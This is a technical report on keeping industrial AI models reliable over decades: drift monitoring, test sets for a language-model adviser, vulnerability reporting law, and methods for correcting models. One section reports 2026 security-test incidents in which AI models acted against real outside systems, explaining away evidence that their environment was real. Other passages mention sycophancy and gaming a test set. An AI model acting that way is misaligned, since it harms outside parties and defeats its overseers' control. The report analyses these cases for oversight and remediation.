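Predictive controllers can also hide errors in their models. In the common design, the controller compares its last prediction with the measurement and adds the difference to its next predictions. This keeps the process on target even when the model is somewhat wrong. Engineers can still detect a worsening model by recording the size of these corrections, which tend to grow as the model's errors do.

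Plants also correct soft sensors with laboratory results, which can hide a fault from the CUSUM. Suppose each correction at the example plant removes 30% of the remaining error, and the sensor suddenly starts to read 6 ppm low. The average standardised errors are then 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. After subtracting the allowance of 0.5, the first adds 0.5 to the CUSUM, the second adds 0.2, and the rest add nothing, so the total of 0.7 is far below the alarm level of 5. The plant should therefore calculate the CUSUM from the uncorrected estimates, even if operators see only the corrected ones.

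### Rare dangerous conditions

A model can be accurate nearly all the time but wrong when accuracy matters most. Suppose the soft sensor reads 15 ppm too low above 170 °C, and the plant now runs above that temperature 1% of the time. The average error is then only 0.15 ppm, too small for any practical chart to detect.

The alarm is more likely to detect the model's error when the plant runs hot in long spells. In a two-day spell, the laboratory takes four samples, each about 2.5 standard deviations off. The sum rises by about 2 with each sample and passes the alarm threshold of 5 on the third. A three-hour spell has only a 25% chance of including a laboratory sample, and one sample would not set off the alarm. The operators should take an extra sample whenever the plant runs hot, and the engineer should keep a separate error record for those conditions.

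Monitoring is harder still for accidents, because a plant may never have had the one its model is supposed to predict. Abukwaik and colleagues report that industrial data contains far too few examples of shutdowns, pump trips and safety interlocks. They add that common ways of trying out software, such as giving a new version to a few users first, depend on feedback that comes too rarely in a plant. Studer and colleagues state that their quality methods are not designed for safety-critical systems. Good monitoring results are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in an emergency.

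### Alarms that nobody believes

With one false alarm per model every 233 days, a site monitoring 50 models would have about 78 false alarms a year. If real drift affected each model once every two years, roughly three out of four alarms would be false. CISA and its co-authors warn that mistaken alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. They advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real events.

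Raising the alarm level from 5 to 6 would cut the number of alarms to about 29 a year. A real shift of one standard deviation would take one more day to detect, and a shift a quarter that size would take nearly two months longer. The site could also send drift alarms to an engineer the next morning instead of to the control room at night. An estimate that is 6 ppm off rarely needs a response within minutes, and the operators already have other alarms that need one that quickly.

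Operators may rely too heavily on a model that has worked well for years. CISA and its co-authors warn that operators may miss critical information if the model misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment without the model. In a deployment lasting decades, some of the people expected to catch the model's errors will never have worked without it.

### Repeated test questions for a language model

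Between updates, the owner can also put the hosted adviser's stored test questions to it on a schedule, for example the same 200 questions every Monday. Each question needs an approved answer and a list of dangerous mistakes. Software can pick out the answers that changed, so that operators have fewer to mark. The plant should keep the current version record with each week's answers.

Asking the model the same questions repeatedly can reveal changes that the version name does not, such as a new filter on the supplier's servers or a changed instruction in the vendor's product. The owner can also track the number of wrong answers over time with a CUSUM chart, which ISO's standard covers for results that fall into two classes, such as right and wrong.

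One answer to each question is not enough, because the model's answers vary. Suppose a question gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time. Asking it once a week gives the owner only a 41% chance of seeing a dangerous answer within a year, while asking it 20 times a week gives a 55% chance within four weeks. Repeating all 200 questions that often would require 4,000 answers a week, so the owner should repeat mainly the questions where a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

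The approved answers can also go out of date. If the plant replaces a pump during a shutdown, the correct starting procedure may change, and an adviser that gives the old one would still pass the test. Whoever approves a change to the plant should check the test questions at the same time. If another language model marks the answers, retiring that model can change the scores even though the adviser is the same.

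The biggest weakness of a test set is that people write the questions in advance. They tend to write complete, tidy sentences, while an operator on a night shift may type half a sentence with the wrong pump number. The set will also lack questions about faults nobody has imagined. If the vendor sees the questions and tunes the AI adviser to answer them, the score will rise without the adviser becoming safer.

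The owner should therefore keep part of the set private and add new questions from the adviser's logs. Operators can also review a random sample of real answers. If they check 20 a week for a year and find none that are dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers is probably below 0.3%. At 100 answers a day, that could still mean two a week.

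## Who must report faults and supply fixes, and for how long

The example plant's laboratory could take months to notice that the soft sensor reads low in hot running. Another customer of the same vendor may have noticed a year earlier. Whether the example plant hears about it depends on what the vendor must tell its customers, and whether a correction follows depends on how long the vendor must support the product. For security flaws, industry has an established warning system and Europe has a new law on support, but neither is well suited to behavioural faults like this one.

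### How news of a software flaw reaches a plant

If a researcher finds a security flaw in the runtime that executes the soft sensor, the flaw first gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that CISA sponsors. The researcher, the vendor and the owner can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and the authority for a product is often its vendor.

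Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a numbering authority must publish a record within 72 hours of making a CVE number public. The record must list at least one product that is or might be affected. If a vendor finds the flaw in another supplier's component, and that supplier is also a numbering authority, the vendor must notify the supplier and let it assign the number. Products that share the faulty code share the number, so an owner can search for all of them at once. This works only if each vendor knows that its product contains the component, as URGENT/11 showed.

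The vendor then publishes an advisory. Siemens and many other industrial vendors use the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format. The advisory can include a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives each product version one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The plant's software compares the listed versions with the plant's inventory. If the vendor has marked the plant's version "not affected" because that version never uses the faulty function, the owner does not need to act.

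CVE numbering authorities should also assign numbers to flaws in products that no longer get fixes, and tag them "unsupported-when-assigned". The owner of a 15-year-old PC can then still be warned about a flaw that won't be patched.

### Where a behavioural fault drops out

Now suppose the vendor learns from another customer that the sensor reads 15 ppm too low above 170 °C.

| Step | Security flaw in the runtime | Sensor reads low when hot |
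|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE number | Probably none |
| Severity | Score, often from the vendor | No common scale |
| Affected versions | Listed in the record and the advisory | Known only if the vendor tests each version |
| Delivery | Public advisory that software can read | An email, a phone call or nothing |

The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to decide whether a fault qualifies based only on the type of technology, so they can't exclude this one just because it involves AI. But the program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit, or as conditions that allow a violation of security policy, and a fault caused by hot weather probably doesn't meet that definition. Authorities also should not assign CVE numbers to behaviour without a security impact, or to products that were never publicly available. The availability rule might exclude a sensor that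 the vendor tuned for one plant.

A determined vendor could probably get a number anyway, though it isn't required to try. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should normally agree, and an authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against listing models in the CVE catalogue. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because most attacks on models work on machine learning in general, and the application around the model should block them. Its one exception is a model whose training data somebody deliberately poisoned.

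That argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share. The soft sensor's fault is different because it belongs to one set of weights, and the vendor could correct it by supplying another. It therefore passes NVIDIA's second question and fails only the one about security. Behavioural faults seem to need their own identifiers, whether or not the CVE catalogue is the right place for them.

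Software flaws are usually given a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker could get in and what damage they could do. The US standards agency, NIST, used to add its own score to every flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April NIST has no longer routinely scored flaws already scored by the authority that assigned their CVE number (NIST, 2026). That authority can be the company that made the product, so the company's own score is often the only one.

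The vendor should publish the conditions, direction and size of the soft sensor's error and let each owner work out the effect. A single score would be of little use because the effect depends on how much impurity the product may contain. An error of 15 ppm hardly matters if the limit is 500 ppm, but it matters a great deal if the limit is 160 ppm.

For the hosted adviser, a fault could come from the base model, the vendor's fine-tuning or the vendor's instructions to the model. The vendor has to know exactly which base version it used, and a complete bill of materials would record this. Even with that record, the vendor would have to mark its product "under investigation" until it had run its own tests.

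### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its co-authors comes closest to filling the gap for industrial equipment. The agencies say owners should demand that AI vendors disclose any indication that the AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action", as well as ordinary security flaws. This covers the soft sensor's fault, and the threshold is low because an indication is enough. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline or format for the vendor's notices, so owners who want them have to require them by contract.

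The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed members on which AI flaws should get a CVE number. The results were surprisingly mixed, according to minutes from January (CVE Program, 2025). The group has also drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The playbook covers problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. According to CVE Board minutes, the group largely agrees with NVIDIA that most issues arise in applications, not models.

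Researchers' categories have a similar limit. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts published flaws into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. A model that gives wrong results in hot weather has no obvious place among them. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that the existing system for numbering and scoring flaws was built for traditional threats and does not suit AI.

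*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes a broader proposal. It calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a coordinating body that passes each report to every company it may concern. This body would matter most for faults in a shared base model.

Much of the CVE Program's work on AI in 2026 has had a different focus. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would bring in AI companies as finders of software flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with an AI safety arm, also became a numbering authority, but TechInformed reports that its initial scope covers only its own software tools. At a July forum, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that the growing number of reports was adding work at every stage. People who are already behind on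 ordinary software flaws may be slow to take on a new kind.

### What the 2026 test incidents told customers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside systems during security tests. The tests ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. The models in Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake, while AISI had allowed it on purpose. These disclosures are examples of what a customer can learn about a behavioural fault from a supplier or a government tester.

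| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model |
| 4 August | AISI reports an incident in its own tests | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September | Anthropic reassesses the three incidents and adds a fourth, from January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth |
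| 23 October | AISI examines why one model acted as it did | Claude Mythos 5 |

The first two dates are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the last is on AISI's blog. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and published a week later. Anthropic first had to search old records. It found three incidents in the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, but missed a set of transcripts, and found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened.

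Suppose the vendor of the example plant's adviser was still using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not retire until 30 November. In July the vendor would have learned that other versions were involved in the incidents, which Anthropic considered closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic changed its assessment, describing biased reasoning, in which models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing a task. A vendor that read only the July report would have attributed the problem to badly configured tests.

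In the September assessment, Anthropic also looked at models as far back as the Claude 4 series and found that biased reasoning had generally decreased over time, with the lowest rates in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The vendor could infer that its older model might be more prone to the fault than the newest ones. But Mythos 5 did worst in several of the tests, so a newer model is not always better. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement. If so, the vendor could get the benefit only by switching models.

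AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of them: nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but about nine runs each is too few to rule out such behavior in any of them. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of completing nine without misbehaving. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

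GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model OpenAI was recommending in August to replace GPT-5. A vendor testing it then had good reason to read AISI's report, but would have had to come across it. With a machine-readable advisory, the vendor's software could have matched the version name and picked up the September correction automatically.

How much this matters to a plant is uncertain. Anthropic considers the conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. But a model that tends to explain away inconvenient evidence could do the same with an unexpected instrument reading when it advises a plant. The vendor would have to test for that with plant data.

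### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Europe's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection, which includes most modern control equipment. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer files these reports through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* and must also inform affected users.

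The reporting duty includes products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), which may be the most useful part of the act for an old plant. The duty doesn't cover the soft sensor's fault in hot running, because a flaw is reportable only if a malicious actor has exploited it.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also handle security flaws for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. As Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains, the period must reflect how long customers can expect to use the product, and the act's preamble notes that industrial control systems often stay in use much longer than other products. Manufacturers must state the month and year when support ends at or before the time of purchase, so buyers can compare products.

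The example plant may get none of this protection because, if it opens in 2027, it will probably buy most of its equipment before the main duties start. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance, a software version counts as placed on the market when the manufacturer first supplies it, and later downloads of the same version don't count again. A version first supplied in November 2027 could therefore have no support period under the act, even if a plant downloads it in 2030. A sensor tuned for a new customer might still be covered, because the Commission treats variants with different configurations as separate products.

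It is less clear whether the act covers hosted models. Software that runs only on a supplier's servers is usually outside the act, but remote processing that a product needs in order to work can be inside it. Addleshaw Goddard lists three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. The adviser clearly meets the first two, and its vendor's own server software probably meets the third. A general base model from another company probably doesn't, so it would fall outside the act even though it is the part most likely to contain a behavioural fault.

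An update can restart some obligations, because the law treats a product as new if the update changes its purpose, significantly alters its security risk or affects its compliance. According to Orrick, the manufacturer must then reassess the support period but need not extend it. Retraining the softsensor to read correctly above 170 °C would probably not make it a new product.

### Product liability and the AI Act

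The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers harm from unsafe behaviour whether or not an attacker was involved. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. This gives the soft sensor's vendor a reason to warn customers and correct the fault, although the directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates.

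Only individuals can claim under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers injury and damage to property that isn't used solely for business. An injured worker or neighbour might have a claim, but the plant owner can't recover the cost of a spoiled batch. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period.

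The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to watch for behavioural faults. Providers of "high-risk" systems must collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The original starting dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these to, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws.

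Neither model at the example plant is likely to count as high-risk. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. A model used as a safety component of pressure equipment might qualify under the other route. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A water company could therefore install a model in 2027 and run it unchanged for decades without these duties applying to its supplier.

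Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission. This information goes to the adviser's vendor and the regulator, so the owner still depends on the vendor to pass it on.

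### Duties in the United States

No general US law requires manufacturers to support industrial equipment for a minimum period. Most reporting duties fall on owners. A chemical plant's owner must tell the federal Chemical Safety Board within eight hours of an accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect, which was due in October 2025 but was delayed.

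The electricity industry goes further. NERC's supplier standard, CIP-013, requires large utilities to plan how they will get vendors to disclose known flaws and notify them of security incidents. Like the patching rule, it covers only security, so a power station could comply fully without ever asking vendors about wrong advice from an AI model.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control that injures or kills somebody. A soft sensor that spoils a batch is far below that threshold, and its vendor is not the kind of developer the law covers.

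### Support periods and the plant's 30 years

The table assumes that the example plant buys each product in its first year and that the relevant law applies. The Windows row uses a start date of October 2027.

| Commitment | Length | Years of plant life left over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, minimum support | 5 years | 25 |
| Windows 11 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2024 | 7 years | 23 |
| AI Act, keeping technical documents | 10 years | 20 |
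| Product Liability Directive, ordinary claims | 10 years | 20 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, keeping a security update from year 5 available | To year 15 | 15 |
| Product Liability Directive, slow-to-appear injuries | 25 years | 5 |

None of these commitments lasts until the end of the plant's life, and only the first two involve making new fixes, which are for security flaws. The owner has to get everything else by contract.

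For the soft sensor, the vendor could promise to report any confirmed error above 10 ppm within five working days, for every version a customer still runs. The notice should include the operating conditions and a set of readings that reproduces the error, so the plant can check its own copy. The contract should also set a price for retraining and say how long the offer lasts. A promise of "reasonable support" leaves the vendor and the plant to argue about these terms after something has gone wrong.

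The adviser's vendor can promise to pass on notices from its base model's developer within a week, though it can't promise what the developer will do. CISA and its co-authors also advise owners to write AI support, incident response and audit rights into cloud contracts, and to ask whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor. A single plant has little chance of changing a large developer's terms, but it has a better chance of changing those of an equipment vendor that wants to sell it a turbine.

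### When the supplier fails

A contract is useful only while the supplier is still there to carry it out. If, for illustration, a supplier has a 3% chance each year of closing or leaving the business, it has an 86% chance of lasting five years and a 40% chance of lasting 30. If the adviser depends on a developer, a vendor and an integrator, each with the same independent risk, the chance that all three last 30 years is about 6%.

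Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is going out of business and can no longer comply must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes, but nobody has to take over the support. In a US bankruptcy, a customer can often keep using licensed software under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, but the bankrupt company doesn't have to keep maintaining it. A sensor that checks a licence server every month could stop working if that server shuts down, even though the customer still has the right to use its software.

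The contract should therefore let the plant run the model without the licence server if the vendor closes, and should trigger the escrow release before the vendor's last engineer leaves. Takeovers are probably a more common problem than bankruptcy. The new owner may keep the company but drop the product, so the end of support should also trigger the release.

### Whether support should be open-ended

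Manufacturers have a reasonable case against supporting a model for as long as anyone uses it. If the soft sensor's vendor releases a new generation every two years, its 40 customers could eventually be spread over 15 generations. The vendor would need old compilers and chips, and engineers who understood them, perhaps for a single customer. It can't know in 2027 what that will cost in 2055, so it would have to charge every buyer for the risk or stop selling to long-lived plants. It also depends on chip makers and software suppliers that haven't promised indefinite support. EU law accepts part of this argument. The Commission's guidance allows manufacturers of complex, long-lived systems to document a technical constraint and use other protective measures where they can't meet a requirement directly.

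Owners reply that the vendor knew how long a chemical plant lasts when it sold the sensor. The vendor often has the only copy of the training data and tools, so the owner can't simply hire somebody else to fix the model. Long support is also possible for some products, as Siemens has shown with its S7-300 controller.

Vendors and owners disagree mostly about fixes, which cost much more than warnings. A vendor with 40 customers can email all of them about a fault in an afternoon, without the old compiler that a fix might need. A vendor should have to report known faults for as long as it is in business and anyone runs the model, even after it stops supplying fixes. It seems fair to require fixes for a fixed period, with a paid extension available, provided that the owner gets the training data and tools when the period ends.

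## Correcting a model's behaviour

Suppose the soft sensor reads 15 ppm too low above 170 °C and its vendor agrees to fix it. The vendor can do this in several ways. Most of them also exist for the language model that advises the operators, but they work differently on a model with billions of weights that runs on a supplier's servers.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Local soft sensor | Large language model |
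|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A stored copy | Everything since that version | Minutes, if the plant has the files | Possible while the supplier still offers the old version |
| Retraining | Old and new readings with laboratory results | All the weights | The usual method | Too expensive for anyone but the developer |
| Guaranteed repair | Exact limits on the output | A few weights, or a small added part | Practical | Model too large |
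| Fine-tuning | Example questions with approved answers | Many weights, slightly | Much the same as retraining | Needs the weights or a supplier's service |
| Editing | One fact and its correct answer | Selected weights | No use | Needs the weights; unreliable |
| Unlearning | Content to remove and content to keep | Many weights, very slightly | Easier to retrain without the bad data | Needs the weights; may not last |
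| Changing the prompt | Written instructions | No weights | Has no prompt | Minutes, but the model may not comply |

### Correcting the soft sensor

If last month's update caused the low readings, an engineer can restore the previous files, along with the matching scaling and alarm thresholds. The plant then loses the update's other improvements. If the sensor has never been accurate in hot running, no earlier version will help and the vendor has to retrain the model.

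Correcting a model this small takes little computing time, but data may be scarce. If the plant runs above 170 °C for 1% of the time, only about 29 of the 2,900 laboratory results between two shutdowns come from those conditions. With the usual scatter of 6 ppm, 29 results are enough to estimate the average error to within about 2 ppm. That is enough to confirm a 15 ppm fault, but probably not to show how it varies with pressure. The plant can help most by taking extra samples when it runs above 170 °C.

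The vendor also has to decide how much old data to include. *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Sen, Nielsen and colleagues) tested this on data from three manufacturing processes. In one, a model flagged abnormal vibrations in Bosch milling machines. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.89 on data from February 2019 and 0.49 on data from August 2021. The score was even lower between those dates, partly because those batches contained few abnormal vibrations.

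Retraining the model on each new batch alone made it perform worse on older data. One batch contained no abnormal vibrations, and after training on it the model scored 0.005 on older data. Mixing in 20% of the old data kept that score at 0.66.

Sen and colleagues conclude that 20% of the old data is adequate, but in the last milling batch, keeping all of it gave better results on both old and new data. A plant with only 2,900 laboratory results every four years has no reason to discard any unless the process has changed. In the last batch from a piston rod factory, a model trained with all the old data did worse on new data than one trained with 20% of it. If the example plant has a new catalyst, results from before the change may mislead the new model.

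In the third process, the cutting tool wore down further than it had in any of the training data, and no amount of old data made the predictions for new cuts usable. Retraining the soft sensor without hot samples would probably fail in the same way.

### Repair with a mathematical guarantee

The vendor could also leave the sensor's weights alone and add a correction, in ppm, to the estimate:

*correction* = 7.5 × [max(0, *T* − 170) − max(0, *T* − 172)]

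The correction is zero up to 170 °C, rises to 15 ppm at 172 °C and stays there. It therefore leaves every estimate at or below 170 °C unchanged and raises every estimate from 172 °C upwards by exactly 15 ppm. Simple algebra proves this for all possible readings, so nobody has to test them one by one.

Many neural networks consist of units that calculate max(0, *x*), so engineers can repair a small network in a similar way. Such a network divides the possible readings into regions, and inside each region its output follows a linear formula like the soft sensor's. If an engineer changes only the last layer's weights, the regions don't move and the output depends linearly on the new weights.

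The engineer can then write the requirements as linear inequalities. For example, estimates in one region must stay within 2 ppm of the old ones, and those in another must rise by 13 to 17 ppm. If the inequalities hold at the corners of a region, they hold everywhere inside it. A standard technique called linear programming finds the smallest change that meets all the requirements, or shows that none exists. The number of regions grows very quickly with the size of the network, so the method can't be used on large language models.

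The guarantee covers only the correction's arithmetic, so the sensor's readings can still be wrong. Between 170 and 172 °C, the corrected sensor reads up to 15 ppm low. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the correction starts 3 °C above the intended temperature.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A vendor might fine-tune the adviser on a few hundred questions from operators, paired with approved answers. The plant mainly contributes the time of experienced operators, who have to write and check the answers. The vendor also needs either the model's weights or a supplier's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve service.

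Fine-tuning a model on new examples changes weights that it also uses for other answers. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 19,000 facts, one after another. The model's score for giving the intended answers fell from 36% to 9%. This was a severe test, because a vendor would normally train on all its examples together, but it suggests that a vendor shouldn't spend years correcting faults one at a time by fine-tuning the same copy.

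Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless examples can do this. A vendor that fine-tunes the adviser on pump manuals could make it more willing to explain how to bypass an interlock. The vendor should repeat all the safety questions after fine-tuning, including those on subjects the new examples don't cover.

### Editing selected weights

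Suppose the adviser gives the wrong maximum temperature for one pump. Editing methods try to change that fact and nothing else. In one layer of the model, a grid of weights *W* turns an internal pattern *k*, which represents the question, into a pattern *v*, from which later layers produce the answer. The editor works out a pattern *u* that would lead to the correct answer. In its simplest form, the edit is then:

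*W*′ = *W* + (*u* − *v*) *k*ᵀ / |*k*|²

The new grid turns *k* into exactly *u*. It also changes the result for any other pattern that overlaps with *k*, in proportion to the overlap. Practical editing methods adjust the formula to change the results for common patterns as little as possible.

Published success rates for editing are much too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies reported about 96% success, but that edits corrected only 38.5% of a model's wrong answers under realistic conditions. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%. The earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, and cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. They therefore could not detect that some edited models gave the right answer and then carried on with wrong information.

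Making many edits can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical corrections, Llama models scored zero on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests after 100 edits with MEMIT, an older method. AlphaEdit, a newer method, preserved most abilities.

Editing often fails within a few thousand edits. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because each edit tends to make the numbers in *W* larger, which leads the editor to calculate larger targets for the next edit, and *W* grows roughly exponentially. They scale every target back to a size typical of the original model, which raised average success from 52% to 89%, with no clear breakdown over about 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, also reports that editing still works after 20,000 edits.

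Even with the remedy, Llama 3's score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 90% to 60% in one of the two long tests. A plant would need far fewer edits than the test made, but its operators would still find a loss like that hard to accept. If a single pump temperature is wrong, it seems safer to correct the document that the adviser consults. Editing one fact also wouldn't do much about a general tendency, such as the recklessness in the 2026 test incidents.

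### Unlearning and the effect of rounding

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if certain material had never been in its training data. A vendor might need it if an assistant repeats one customer's confidential procedure to another. The vendor trains the model to do badly on the material to be removed and well on a sample of what it should keep.

An unlearning method that doesn't also preserve what the model should keep can destroy the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that scored zero on both the news articles it was meant to forget and those it was meant to keep. Most methods therefore change the weights very little, which causes a problem when somebody compresses the model to fit on smaller hardware.

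Compression rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.32, the permitted values are about 0.04 apart at 4 bits and 0.0025 apart at 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) measured an average change of about 0.00003 per weight from unlearning. At 4 bits, this change moves fewer than one weight in 1,000 to a different value, so the compressed model is almost identical to the one before unlearning. At 8 bits, it moves about one in 100.

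*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first reported that compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget. With unlearning methods designed to protect other abilities, models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In the 2026 experiments on news articles, the figures were about 13% and 54%. Rounding to 8 bits does much less harm, which *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes to the finer spacing of the permitted values.

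Newer methods can make removal last, but the model also loses some of the knowledge or ability it should keep. Wang, Deng and their co-authors simulate rounding during unlearning and change only the layers that matter most for the unwanted content. In one comparison at 4 bits, this cut the score for removed knowledge from 54 to 29, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 49 to 32. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removal by another method survived 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability.

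A vendor that installs a language model on a small computer in the plant should therefore test the compressed file, the one operators will use. Rounding can also cancel a small correction to the soft sensor. The 8-bit chip described earlier rounds a temperature weight of 40 to 39.69. If retraining raises the weight to 40.1, the chip still rounds it to 39.69.

### Changing the prompt

The vendor can correct some faults in the adviser by adding a sentence to its standing instructions, such as "Above 170 °C, recommend a laboratory sample before any change to the feed". This takes minutes and doesn't require access to the weights. Plant staff only have to describe the fault and say what the adviser should do instead.

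The model may still ignore the instruction, especially in a long conversation, and the new sentence can affect answers on other subjects. The vendor should therefore rerun the whole set of test questions, and do so again after changing the search software that finds plant documents for the adviser. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures questions on which results get worse when a new search component replaces the old one, with nothing else retrained.

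### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, then a widely used model in its ChatGPT app, by both changing its prompt and returning to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update released on 24 and 25 April had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

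By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Going back to the old version removed all these changes, good and bad, so OpenAI didn't have to know which ones were responsible.

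A plant lacks most of the conditions that let OpenAI roll back GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so one change corrected it for everybody, while the soft sensor's 40 customers each have their own tuned copy. OpenAI also had enough users to notice the problem within two days, a period in which the example plant gets only four laboratory results. The old version was still available, and OpenAI could switch to it without asking each customer to approve the change.

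Central control also meant the fault reached users within two days. An adviser that requests a dated version of a model through a supplier's API shouldn't receive sudden changes like this one, but it won't receive the quick correction either.

### Cases that get worse

A corrected model can be better on average and still give wrong answers that the old one got right. Researchers call each of these a negative flip. Suppose a vendor tests two versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases:

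| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 96% because the new version fixes 300 cases and breaks 200. The negative flip rate is the number of broken cases divided by all cases:

*negative flip rate* = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

Half of the new version's 400 errors are therefore in cases where operators had good reason to trust the old one. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, 3.8% of cases (95% × 4%) would have gone from right to wrong. Only 2% did, so the new version has kept some of the old one's behaviour, but far from all of it.

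Some researchers take the cases the old version got right and calculate the share that the new version gets wrong, which is 2.1% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition for real updates of downloadable language models. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 percentage points, but 29% of the answers that had been right (365 of 1,245) became wrong. On school-level maths problems, the figure was only 2.6%.

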